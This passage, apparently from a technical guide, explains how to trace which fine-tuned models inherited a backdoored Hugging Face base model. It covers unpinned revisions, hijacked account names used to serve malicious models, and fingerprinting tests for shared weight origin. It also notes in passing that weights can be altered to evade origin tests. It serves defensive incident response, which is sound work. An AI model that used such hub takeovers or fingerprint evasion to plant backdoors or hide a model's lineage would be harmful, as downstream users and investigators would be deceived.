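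Programs that use the Transformers library usually load a model with the `from_pretrained` function. The programmer enters the model's name and can add a revision, which may be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Without a revision, the function uses the main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The same line of code can therefore load different weights after that branch is updated.

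Suppose a publisher uploads a model on 1 March, replaces the weights on 10 March with a version that contains a backdoor, and replaces them again on 24 March with clean weights. A researcher discloses the backdoor in June. Five fully fine-tuned models list the publisher's model as their parent.

| Fine-tune for | First upload | Evidence of the revision | Built on the flawed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
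| Legal text | 6 March | upload date | no |
| Medical text | 15 March | none | unknown |
| Chat | 2 April | training script specifies the 10 March commit | yes |
| Code | 2 April | training script specifies the 24 March commit | no |
| Translation | 2 April | none | unknown |

The legal model is older than the flawed weights, so it can't descend from them. The medical model appeared while they were current, but its maker may have downloaded the base a week earlier. The translation model could come from any of the three revisions. Only the chat model definitely started from the flawed weights, and a test must still show whether it has the backdoor.

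An adapter published without its base runs on whatever weights the main branch pointed to when the user downloaded the base, unless the adapter's configuration specifies a revision. Users of the same adapter therefore got the backdoor if they downloaded the base on 15 March, but not if they downloaded it on 2 April.

### How often files change without notice

Chen and colleagues found substantive updates in 145,445 models, or 8.0%, over the 17 weeks their snapshots covered. Base models seem to change more often. Of the updated models, 13,666 had derivatives, which is about 28% of the 49,648 models with derivatives in the June survey.

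These figures do not measure how often weights changed. Chen and colleagues ignored commits that only edited documentation and counted a commit as substantive if its title included a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". This rule would count a repaired tokenizer but miss new weights uploaded under an uninformative title.

Only 1,899 models (0.1%) used the field that announces a newer version. That field links to a different repository, so a publisher who replaces files under the same name has no reason to fill it in. Comparing the 0.1% with the 8.0% therefore makes publishers look more secretive than they are, and the field doesn't help in finding such replacements.

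Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. For 40.87% of the changes to weight files, neither the version in the model's name nor the documentation reflected the change. They also found 148 different naming practices, and no significant difference between the kinds of change given major and minor version numbers. An investigator therefore can't safely assume that v1.1 has almost the same weights as v1.0, and should instead read the base model's commit history and list every commit that changed the part of the download that contains the flaw.

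### How few programs fix a revision

Programmers can avoid unannounced changes to a model by pinning it, which means specifying a commit hash whenever they load it. An investigator can then tell from the hash exactly which revision the program used.

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined the 1,668 repositories that use Transformers among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. Their headline figure is that 99% have an unsafe configuration, which is true only if partially safe repositories are included. They counted 1,618 (97.0%) as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe.

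Hinds and Kammel counted code as "unsafe" if it specified a branch name or tag, as well as if it specified no revision. They applied this rule to tokenizers, datasets and single files as well as model weights, and did not publish a breakdown. Treating tags as unsafe makes sense for preventing attacks, because someone who takes over an account can move a tag. But a tag is still useful evidence for tracing a revision afterwards, provided nobody has moved it.

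*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined the code of 401 popular applications as of February 2024 and found that only 47 (12%) specified any version of a model, tags included. All 47 did so only in the code, not in a configuration file or documentation. Someone searching for revisions therefore has to read the source code, where the call that loads the model may take its settings from a variable elsewhere in the program.

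Both studies looked at programs that use models, and neither measured whether people who make derivatives pin the base model's revision. Most makers probably don't pin it either, because they often load the base with the same function as those programs.

The current code may also differ from the code that was running when the flaw was present. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 projects and found that 406 of 2,814 release-to-release changes added, removed or switched a model. Developers documented these model changes less routinely than changes to software libraries. An investigator should therefore check the release that was current during the flawed period, though this won't reveal whether the weights changed under the same name.

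Hosted models have the same problem. *gpt-4o* is an alias that OpenAI can point to newer versions, while *gpt-4o-2024-11-20* is a fixed snapshot. According to *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a provider can change the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias without notice.

A program that loads the main branch gets the repaired weights at its next download, but a program pinned to the flawed commit keeps using it until someone edits the code. Users who pinned that commit are the easiest to identify and most need a warning.

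### When a name passes to someone else

A repository's name can also come to refer to an unrelated model. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a model under the old model's name, and programs that loaded the model by name would fetch the new files.

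If the original owner had only deleted the model, programs that load it would fail until someone reused its name, and the failures might alert their users. The danger is harder to notice when the owner has transferred the model to another account and then deleted the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs keep working. Once someone else registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same programs load that person's files.

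Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial services that offered models from Hugging Face. On each, the researchers found models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the model through the service, they gained control of the environment it ran in. They also found thousands of open-source projects that used names open to takeover. Google has scanned daily for orphaned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

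A reused name can connect a derivative to the wrong parent. If a derivative from 2024 lists a parent whose current repository was created in 2026, it must come from an earlier model of that name, and a flaw in the current model is not evidence of a flaw in the derivative. An investigator can detect such cases by comparing the two creation dates. If a repository has been transferred, the investigator should search for both its old and new names, because older model cards may still use the old one.

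### Recovering the revision afterwards

The quickest check is to look for a commit hash that the maker or their software recorded. In adapters made with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, the configuration file has an optional field for the base model's revision. According to *Models*, a page of the PEFT documentation, if the maker leaves this field unset, the saved adapter will load the base's main revision. A forum thread, *I wonder how to merge my PEFT adapter with the base model*, shows one adapter's configuration, with LLM4Binary/llm4decompile-1.3b-v1.5 as the base and "None" as the revision. A field containing "main" is no more informative than an unset one, because main has moved since.

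Makers who didn't write down the revision may still have a record of it on their own machines. According to a reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, another forum thread, Hugging Face's software stores downloaded files in folders named after the commit they came from. A maker can compare those folder names with the flawed commits. This doesn't work if the maker has cleared the cache or rented the machine, and if there are several folders, there may be several possible revisions. The same reply describes a rarer problem, where a program that loads a model file by file from main may request main afresh for each file, so an update partway through could leave it with files from two revisions. Only the maker can do this check, but it may be the best one available for private derivatives.

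If a public derivative has no recorded base revision, its upload date rules out any revision released later, unless the derivative's maker had early access. The derivative could still come from any earlier revision, since people often keep a downloaded base for months. The relevant date is that of the commit that added the derivative's current weights, because the maker may have created the repository earlier or replaced the original weights later.

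Unchanged files can narrow the range further. Many makers copy the tokenizer, settings or chat template from the base, and a copied file has the same hash as the original. If the base's tokenizer changed on 10 March and a derivative contains the older version, its maker probably downloaded the base before that date. This doesn't help if the publisher changed only the weights, and it can mislead if the maker took the tokenizer from another repository or if the software rewrote the file on saving. Hashes of individual layers are stronger evidence, because any layers the maker froze during fine-tuning may match only one revision.

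When every layer has changed, an investigator can measure how far the derivative's weights are from each stored revision and choose the nearest. Suppose the repair moved the base's weights by a distance of 1, and fine-tuning moved them by 10 in an unrelated direction. The derivative is then 10 away from the revision its maker used and √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, from the other, a difference of only 0.5%. If the fine-tuning had moved the weights even slightly in the direction of the repair, with a cosine of 0.05 between the two directions, the distances would be equal. The method also requires copies of the old revisions, which may be gone if the publisher has deleted the repository.

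Even separate releases can be too similar to tell apart. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights and estimates the probability that one model descends from the other. The tool reports a tie if two bases in the same family both score at least 90% and are within three percentage points of each other. The paper's example is a fine-tune that matches both Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.3. If only v0.1 had a flaw, this result would leave the fine-tune in the "unknown" group. An upload date before v0.3 was released would break the tie, but a fine-tune uploaded later could have come from either version.

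Two commits in one repository may differ much less than v0.1 and v0.3 do. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false positives among 107 pairs, but they excluded pairs such as a v0.1 fine-tune and v0.3 because those models are related. We can therefore learn little from their false positive count about how well the tool can identify a revision.

Quantisation makes the comparison harder. The same tool gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B v0.1 a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. A lightly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B scored 0.9998 against its base. Rounding evidently moved the weights further than fine-tuning did, and it could easily hide a small repair. For a plain quantised copy, it is better to quantise each stored revision with the same software and settings and look for an exact match. This works only if the settings are known and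 the quantisation method gives the same result every time.

If all these methods fail, the derivative should stay on the list as "unknown" and go on to a test for the flaw.

### What checksums and signatures would settle

Much of this work would be unnecessary if makers recorded the base's commit hash when they started training. The loading software already works out which commit "main" refers to, so it could save the hash with the new model automatically. In the invented example, the hash would show exactly which base revision each of the two unknown models was built from.

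A commit hash also protects against reused names. A newcomer can copy a repository's name but can't upload different files under the old commit's hash, so a program pinned to that hash should fail to load instead of silently loading the wrong model. But the hash depends on the repository's history, so someone who uploads the same weights elsewhere gets a different one. A checksum of each weight file would still match, so a good record would include both.

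A digital signature adds proof of who published the files. The publisher signs a list of the files' checksums with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is genuine and that the files haven't changed. Someone who took over an abandoned account name would not have the key. But users would need to know the right public key beforehand, and their software would have to refuse unsigned files.

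To show which revision a derivative came from, its maker would have to sign a statement listing the checksums of both the base files and the new ones, since a signature on the base alone doesn't identify the derivatives built from it. A dishonest maker could still list the wrong base, and catching the lie would require comparing weights. A publisher's signature on a flawed revision also stays valid after the flaw is discovered, so a valid signature doesn't mean a model is safe. But with signed records, a publisher could announce the checksums of the flawed files, and a company could search its own records for them without revealing its private models.

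## Testing whether two sets of weights share an origin

Upload dates and file hashes help identify a revision once an investigator knows which base to look at. If a model's record lists no parent, or a doubtful one, the investigator can compare its weights with those of the flawed base, provided both are public. The simplest case is a single pair, where false matches are a much smaller problem than in a search of a whole hub.

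### Why fine-tuned weights stay close to the base

Training from scratch moves weights a long way from their random starting values, whereas fine-tuning starts with weights that already work and usually moves them in small steps. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three passes over 52,000 examples in batches of 128, which is about 1,200 steps. At their settings, each step moves a weight by roughly 0.00001, so a weight would move by 0.012 if every step pushed it in the same direction. Most steps partly cancel, and if their directions were random, the total would be about 0.00035. Typical weights in a model of this size are around 0.01 to 0.02.

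The most direct way to measure the movement is to write out all the weights of each model as one long list and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. For unrelated lists with billions of entries, it is close to 0, because agreements and disagreements cancel out.

In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed this cosine between Llama-2-7B and several of its derivatives. Vicuna-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, scored 0.9985. If the two lists, treated as vectors, have the same length, the difference between them is about 5% of that length. A Chinese version trained on 13 billion tokens scored 0.94. CodeLlama-7B, trained on 500 billion tokens, scored 0.53, and Llemma-7B, a mathematics model built on CodeLlama, scored 0.51. Meta had trained Llama 2 itself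 on 2 trillion tokens, so the further training behind these last two models was closer in scale to pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning.

Even 0.51 is far above the scores of unrelated models, which averaged 0.034 across 588 pairs in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). With a cut-off of 0.5, the cosine found 77 of 84 related pairs and made no false matches. A lower cut-off might have found more.

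### Products that survive reordering

The cosine works only if the two models' matrices have the same shape and their entries are in the same order. The order can change without affecting what a model does, because each layer computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and their numbering is arbitrary.

For example, the attention part of a layer calculates how much each token should draw on earlier ones by multiplying two sets of values, queries and keys, unit by unit and adding up the results. Suppose the query matrix has the entries (3, −1) and the key matrix has (2, 4). The result is 3×2 + (−1)×4 = 2. Swapping the two units in both matrices gives (−1, 3) and (4, 2), and the result is still 2. But the cosine between the old and new query entries is −0.6, which would suggest that the matrices have nothing in common.

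HuRef, a method that Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of matrices instead. Let W_Q and W_K be the query and key matrices, and let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Then

(W_Q P)(W_K P)ᵀ = W_Q P Pᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The same cancellation works for the other two attention matrices and for those in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A further set of positions runs through the whole model, and HuRef cancels any reordering of these by including the vectors that represent selected tokens. In Tang and colleagues' version, these were 4,096 rare tokens, combined with weights from the last two layers.

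With a cut-off of 0.5, HuRef's products identified 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 98 related pairs, again with no false matches among the 672 unrelated pairs, which averaged 0.003. The products are not always steadier than the plain cosine, though. The Chinese Llama model scored 0.73 with HuRef and 0.94 with the cosine.

### Spread curves and singular values

A more compact approach reduces each matrix to one number. The simplest choice is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. For each type of matrix, the score is the correlation between the two models' sequences of standard deviations, taken from the first layer to the last. Reordering hidden units doesn't change a standard deviation, and if the models have different numbers of layers, one sequence can be stretched to the length of the other. But a model with 7 billion weights has only about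 30 layers, so this approach reduces billions of numbers to about 30 for each type of matrix.

Singular values contain more detail. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the amounts of stretch, and they also stay the same when someone reorders the rows or columns.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, used them to summarise the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each hidden unit in the feed-forward part contributes. For each layer, they divided the 128 largest singular values by their sum to get shares pᵢ, then computed

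f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

f is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal shares give f = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give f = 2.6. They then averaged f within each of eight groups of neighbouring layers, which gave each model a fingerprint of eight numbers. They scored each pair of models by the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

Nine pairs of ordinary relatives scored at least 0.973. Six more related pairs, most of them involving pruning, quantisation or distillation, scored at least 0.911. The highest score among the 14 unrelated pairs was 0.229. Unrelated pairs could still score high by coincidence, because each score is based on only eight numbers. If those numbers were random, about one unrelated pair in 20 would score above 0.5. Neither these 14 unrelated pairs nor Cisco's 56 are enough to rule out an error rate of that size.

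### How high unrelated models can score

Chen, Shang and Liu compared three kinds of pairs: models of independent origin, models of different sizes from one series, and models that share a base. They report over 110 pairs, but half are copies with a little random noise added to the weights, which leaves 57 distinct pairs.

Their own measure, Trace, follows √Σσᵢ² through the layers, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Since weights usually average close to zero, this is nearly the spread curve multiplied by a constant. The main difference is that Trace computes a separate correlation for each of seven types of matrix and averages them.

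| Kind of pair | Pairs | Spread-curve correlation | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Shared base | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Both measures perfectly separated the shared-base pairs from the rest. For a flaw in the weights, this is the relevant distinction, because different sizes in a series are usually trained separately. However, none of the 20 shared-base pairs had been retrained as heavily as Llemma, so a cut-off of 0.99 could miss models retrained that heavily.

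Trace was better than the spread curve at telling same-series pairs from independent ones, which could help if a flaw came from training data that a whole series used. A random same-series pair outscored a random independent pair 85% of the time with Trace and 66% of the time with the spread curve. But noise may weaken this advantage. In Chen, Shang and Liu's results, noise lowered the Trace score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.62 to 0.03, and for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from 0.87 to 0.43, although they describe Trace as stable under noise.

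They also measured how far a derivative had moved from its base, by comparing the directions in which each matrix stretches its input most. The similarity score fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they increased the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B from 5,200 examples to 52,000. The score measures only how much the weights changed, so a low score doesn't mean the flaw has probably gone. Quantising Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, with no training, gave a score of 0.357.

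The table's first row is relevant to a public dispute. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' spread curves. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied building the model by further training another company's model.

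Five of the 27 independent pairs had correlations above 0.927, so counting 0.927 as a match would wrongly match nearly one in five of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, from different companies, scored 0.931, and Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.956. A likely reason is that spread curves are smooth and developers use similar training methods. Two curves that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated.

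The correlation doesn't show that Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE independently of Qwen2.5-14B, either. It is well below the scores of the 20 shared-base pairs, but the two models have different architectures, and converting and retraining a model could lower the correlation. Evidence that individual hidden units in one model correspond to those in the other would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

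### A permutation test

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models would score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) generates that comparison from the two models being tested.

The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is meant to reject, is that the weights of the two models are statistically independent. This is true if the models started from separate random weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

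The test relies on the arbitrary numbering of hidden units. Every ordering of the random starting weights is equally likely, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so training is just as likely to produce a model with its units shuffled as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. A shuffled copy produces the same outputs as the original because each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move together, and making one takes almost no computing because it requires no training.

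If the second model was trained independently, the original should be no closer to it than the shuffled copies are. But a fine-tune keeps its base's numbering, so unit 57 in the base is still unit 57 in the fine-tune, and the original will be much closer than any shuffled copy.

With 99 copies, the test works like this:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights, adding up the distances for all layers.
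2. Shuffle the first model's units at random and measure the distance from this copy to the second model. Do this 99 times.
3. Count how many copies are at least as close to the second model as the original is, breaking any ties at random.
4. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (1 + 99).

For Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-1.5-7B, no copy was as close as the original, so p was 1/100, or 0.01. For Llama-2-7B and the unrelated OpenLLaMA-7B, p was 0.26, which means 25 copies were at least as close as the original.

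This p-value is exact. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it will come first exactly 1% of the time, whatever data the models were trained on. The assumptions about training apply only to the model being shuffled, so a developer can shuffle their own model and test it against a stranger's without knowing how the stranger trained theirs. A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would give a result this extreme 1% of the time, not that there is a 1% chance the models are independent.

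With 99 copies, p can't be lower than 0.01, however alike the models are. A p of one in a million would take 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that pairs each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then checks whether the paired units have the same numbers.

Suppose each model has four units. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of one model match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the other, and 0 if they match units 3, 1, 4 and 2. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely by chance, and a standard formula converts it into a p-value. Because the units in each layer can be shuffled separately, the results for different layers are independent, and the researchers could combine all 32 into a single p-value.

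The tests were tried on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. Of these, 69 were related, either as base and derivative or as derivatives of the same base. The faster version gave each of the 69 a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models.

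The related pairs included Llama-2-7B and Llemma. Zhu and colleagues put Llemma's further training at 750 billion tokens, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 700 billion. Either figure is over a third of Llama 2's original training. Although the cosine had dropped to about 0.5, the numbering of the hidden units was still easy to recognise.

The tests also confirmed a real case of undeclared reuse by showing that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral AI model, was not independent of Llama-2-70B. By contrast, Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture as Llama-2-70B but was trained separately, had a p-value of 0.57.

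To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two copies of OLMo, an open 7-billion-weight model, on the same dataset but with different random starting weights and data order. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so sharing an architecture, a dataset and a training method did not make the models look related.

These tests don't show which model came first. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 are related to each other, just as each is related to Llama 2. If a flaw first appeared in Vicuna, a comparison with Vicuna would flag every Llama 2 derivative, most of which never had the flaw. Upload dates and model cards can help separate Vicuna's descendants from its siblings.

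### When the architecture has changed

The first test fails if the two models order their units differently or have different numbers of units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for these cases. It uses the gate matrix and the up matrix, which feed each hidden unit in the feed-forward part of most modern language models. The model multiplies the outputs of the two matrices unit by unit, so anyone who reorders the units in one must reorder those in the other in the same way.

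The test runs the same text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once using the gate outputs and once using the up outputs. The two matchings should agree if the models are related, but only by chance if they are not. For instance, if the gate outputs match unit 12 of one model with unit 900 of a related model, the up outputs should match the same two units.

The resulting score behaved like a p-value in practice, though there is no proof that it is an exact one. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and scores for all 69 related pairs were practically zero. For models without gate matrices, such as GPT-2, the researchers trained a small gated network to imitate the relevant layer and tested that instead. GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes scored about 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and OpenAI's earlier GPT scored 0.36.

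Because the test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, it can also show which parts a derivative inherited. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the result further. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers became the smaller model's 28. It also showed that the 8,192 hidden units kept in the first layer were spread across the original 14,336.

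The faster version of the first test can do something similar for individual matrices of the same shape. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has an unusual mixed architecture, shares some parts with Mistral-7B. In its first layer, the query matrix had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but the gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, so only some of the layer appears to come from Mistral. If researchers know which layers a flaw depends on, results like these can help them decide which derivatives to test first.

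### Comparing activations instead of weights

Other methods give both models the same inputs and compare their activations, the values the models compute internally. These methods require access to the weights, because the tester has to run each model and record its activations.

REEF, one of the best-known methods, uses 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It records each model's activations at layer 18 for the last token of each question. For each model, it builds a 200-by-200 table of the similarities between the questions' activations, and it compares the two models' tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tables are the same size whatever the models' dimensions, and reordering hidden units doesn't affect them.

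Zhang and colleagues' method, AttnDiff, uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how each model's attention shifts between the two versions, keeps the three largest singular values of the shift in each part of the attention system, and uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare these values across models. Processing a model with 7 billion weights takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics card.

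The table below compares these methods with the two weight-based cosines. The scores for Llama-2-7B's derivatives come from Zhang and colleagues, and the averages for unrelated pairs from Tang and colleagues.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Plain cosine | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (370 million tokens) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B (13 billion tokens) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
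| Llemma-7B (700 billion tokens) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B (pruned, then trained further) | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average of unrelated pairs from other families | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The activation methods seem far better in the first four rows, but the last row shows their false positives. At the cut-off of 0.5, REEF and AttnDiff found all 98 related pairs in Tang and colleagues' comparison, but REEF also accepted all 672 unrelated pairs, and AttnDiff accepted 71% of them.

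Part of the cause is statistical. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 values, and CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976. Random samples with this many values are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each is similar only to itself. CKA compares the two sets' tables of similarities between samples, and these tables look alike because both have large numbers on the diagonal and much smaller numbers elsewhere. A corrected version of CKA reduced the score to 0.001.

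The correction only partly solves the problem, because unrelated language models really do develop similar activations. Even with the corrected measure, seven separately trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounted for much of the similarity. In a related comparison, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored slightly higher against Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674), so no cut-off could classify both pairs correctly.

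The evidence on AttnDiff conflicts. Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated models score below 0.22, whereas Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.75. Even in Zhang and colleagues' own test on 36 derivatives and 33 unrelated models, a cut-off of 0.25 found every derivative, but eight unrelated models also scored above it, for a precision of 81.8%. A cut-off of 0.90 removed all the false matches but missed eight derivatives. The higher cut-off is safer for confirming a link, though it is a poor way to rule one out.

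Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes the activations instead of comparing the activations directly. Their method classified all 770 model pairs correctly. However, they ran the comparison themselves and the pairs involved only seven model families, so the method needs testing on other families.

Refusal vectors use activations in a different way. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, gave each model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. At each layer they took the average activations for the harmful prompts, μ_h, and for the harmless ones, μ_s, and computed

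r = (μ_h − μ_s) / |μ_h − μ_s|

The result is the direction in which the model's activations shift when a request calls for a refusal. Averaging r over the middle layers gives one vector per model, and the cosine between two models' vectors is their score. A smaller set of 500 prompts gave nearly the same vectors.

The method matched all 76 derivatives in the test to the correct base family out of six. Eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01. This separates related from unrelated models much more clearly than REEF does, probably because the cosine compares the vectors position by position. A derivative inherits its base's ordering of these positions, which unrelated models don't share. CKA, the measure REEF uses, discards the best evidence of descent by ignoring this ordering, although that lets it compare models of any shape.

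Refusal vectors also have weaknesses. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately undone scored only about 0.5 against their originals. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same model. The method may also work less well on base models without safety training, because they may have no clear refusal direction to measure.

Some activation methods define "related" more broadly. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) look for groups of units that become active together, and treat the 3-billion- and 7-billion-weight Qwen models as related. Such a match can come from similar training without shared weights, so it isn't enough to list a model as having inherited a flaw.

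### Choosing a test and reading a negative result

For two models with the same architecture, the permutation test is the best first choice because its false positive rate is known in advance. If the suspect model has fewer layers or hidden units than the base, the second test is better. The plain cosine is useless if pruning has removed whole units or layers, but it works well if pruning has set individual weights to zero. Three Llama-2-7B derivatives with weights zeroed in this way still scored about 0.96. Some quantised files store weights in a form that a program can't compare directly with the original, and Tang and colleagues had to leave such files out of their cosine results.

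Activation methods are most useful when heavy retraining or pruning has made the weights hard to compare. A high score is then a reason to look more closely, for instance by testing individual layers for inherited units. It should not be taken as proof of a shared origin on its own, because unrelated models can also score high.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. A p-value of 0.6 means only that the test found no sign of a link. The models could still be related if the units were reordered or the inherited part is too small to detect. Someone can also alter the weights to hide a model's origin from some of these tests. If a model card, a configuration file or an unusual shared file points to the flawed base, the model should remain a candidate after a negative comparison.

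## Searching a whole hub for undeclared derivatives by their weights

To find the undeclared derivatives of a flawed base model, an investigator has to compare it with every model on the hub that could descend from it. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 GB, so downloading everything is impractical. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to work from samples instead. For a 7-billion-weight model, it reads 100 to 300 MB, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and requires no graphics card.

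### Reading a sample and comparing it with a catalogue

Files in the safetensors format begin with a header that lists each matrix's name, shape and position in the file. After reading it, modelDNA can request only the parts of the file it needs. It reads 32 runs of 16,384 consecutive weights from each matrix, or about half a million weights per matrix. A fixed formula uses the matrix's role, layer and size to choose where each run starts, so modelDNA samples any two models of the same shape at the same places, as the cosine comparison requires.

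The tool also compares the models' spread curves, largest singular values and normalisation weights, which are a small set of numbers that rescale values between layers. A formula fitted to artificial examples turns the four comparisons into a probability of shared descent. If the tool can't make one of the comparisons, it uses the average for unrelated models instead.

Each fingerprint is about 1.5 MB. The catalogue holds fingerprints of 37 base models, so a scan only has to download part of the suspect model before ranking the 37 by probability. modelDNA reports a match at 90% or more and leaves the result undecided between 50% and 90%. It also labels matches as exact copies, quantised copies, fine-tunes or possible merges, but these labels are less reliable. It identified the right parent for one light fine-tune of Llama-2-7B but labelled it a quantised copy.

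After a disclosure, the search runs in the opposite direction, from one base to its many possible derivatives. The investigator adds the flawed model to the catalogue and scans every model that might descend from it. At two minutes each, scanning 2.9 million repositories over one connection would take eleven years, so faster checks have to come first. The investigator can read a header of a few kilobytes to rule out models whose layers differ from the base's in number or shape. If one repository in 20 passed this filter, 145,000 would remain, and a hundred connections could scan them in two days.

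The filter also removes some real derivatives. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers because its makers extended a 32-layer model, and modelDNA found no match for it. The tool can read GGUF files, but it can't read repositories that contain only the older .bin files or unpack the 4-bit formats GPTQ and AWQ. An adapter uploaded on its own has no base weights to compare. The investigator should list these models as unknown rather than cleared, and check their records.

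### What no false matches in 107 pairs can show

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose parents they could confirm from the publishers' documentation. They left SOLAR and a GPTQ copy out of the scores because they expected the tool to abstain on both. For each of the other 13, modelDNA ranked the right parent first among eight candidates, with a probability of at least 94%. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 90%.

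The test found no errors, but with so few pairs it can't rule out error rates up to 2.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a rate of 2.8%, the chance of no errors in 107 independent pairs is (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁷, or about 5%. Across 2.9 million repositories, that rate would produce about 80,000 false matches with a single flawed base. Across the 145,000 that passed the filter in the example above, it would produce about 4,000.

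The 107 pairs are neither independent nor a random sample of the hub. They involve only 21 models, because Bin Adil and Aamir compared each of the 13 derivatives with several wrong parents, and the parents with one another. All 21 are well-documented language models, and every unrelated pair combines two different families. Many of these pairs are easy to recognize as unrelated, since even their layer counts differ (Gemma-2B has 18 layers, for instance, and Mistral-7B has 32). Once the filter has removed the easy cases, the error rate among the remaining models could be higher than in the test.

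Even so, the true rate is probably far below 2.8%. The cosine of two independent samples of half a million weights should rarely differ from zero by more than a few thousandths. modelDNA measured 0.003 between a quantised copy of Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape. False matches are more likely to come from the spread curves, which can look alike in unrelated models, or from cases where the tool can't compute the cosine.

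Proving a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent unrelated pairs without an error, preferably all of the same shape. No published test is near that size. *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes another weight fingerprint, reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, so its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

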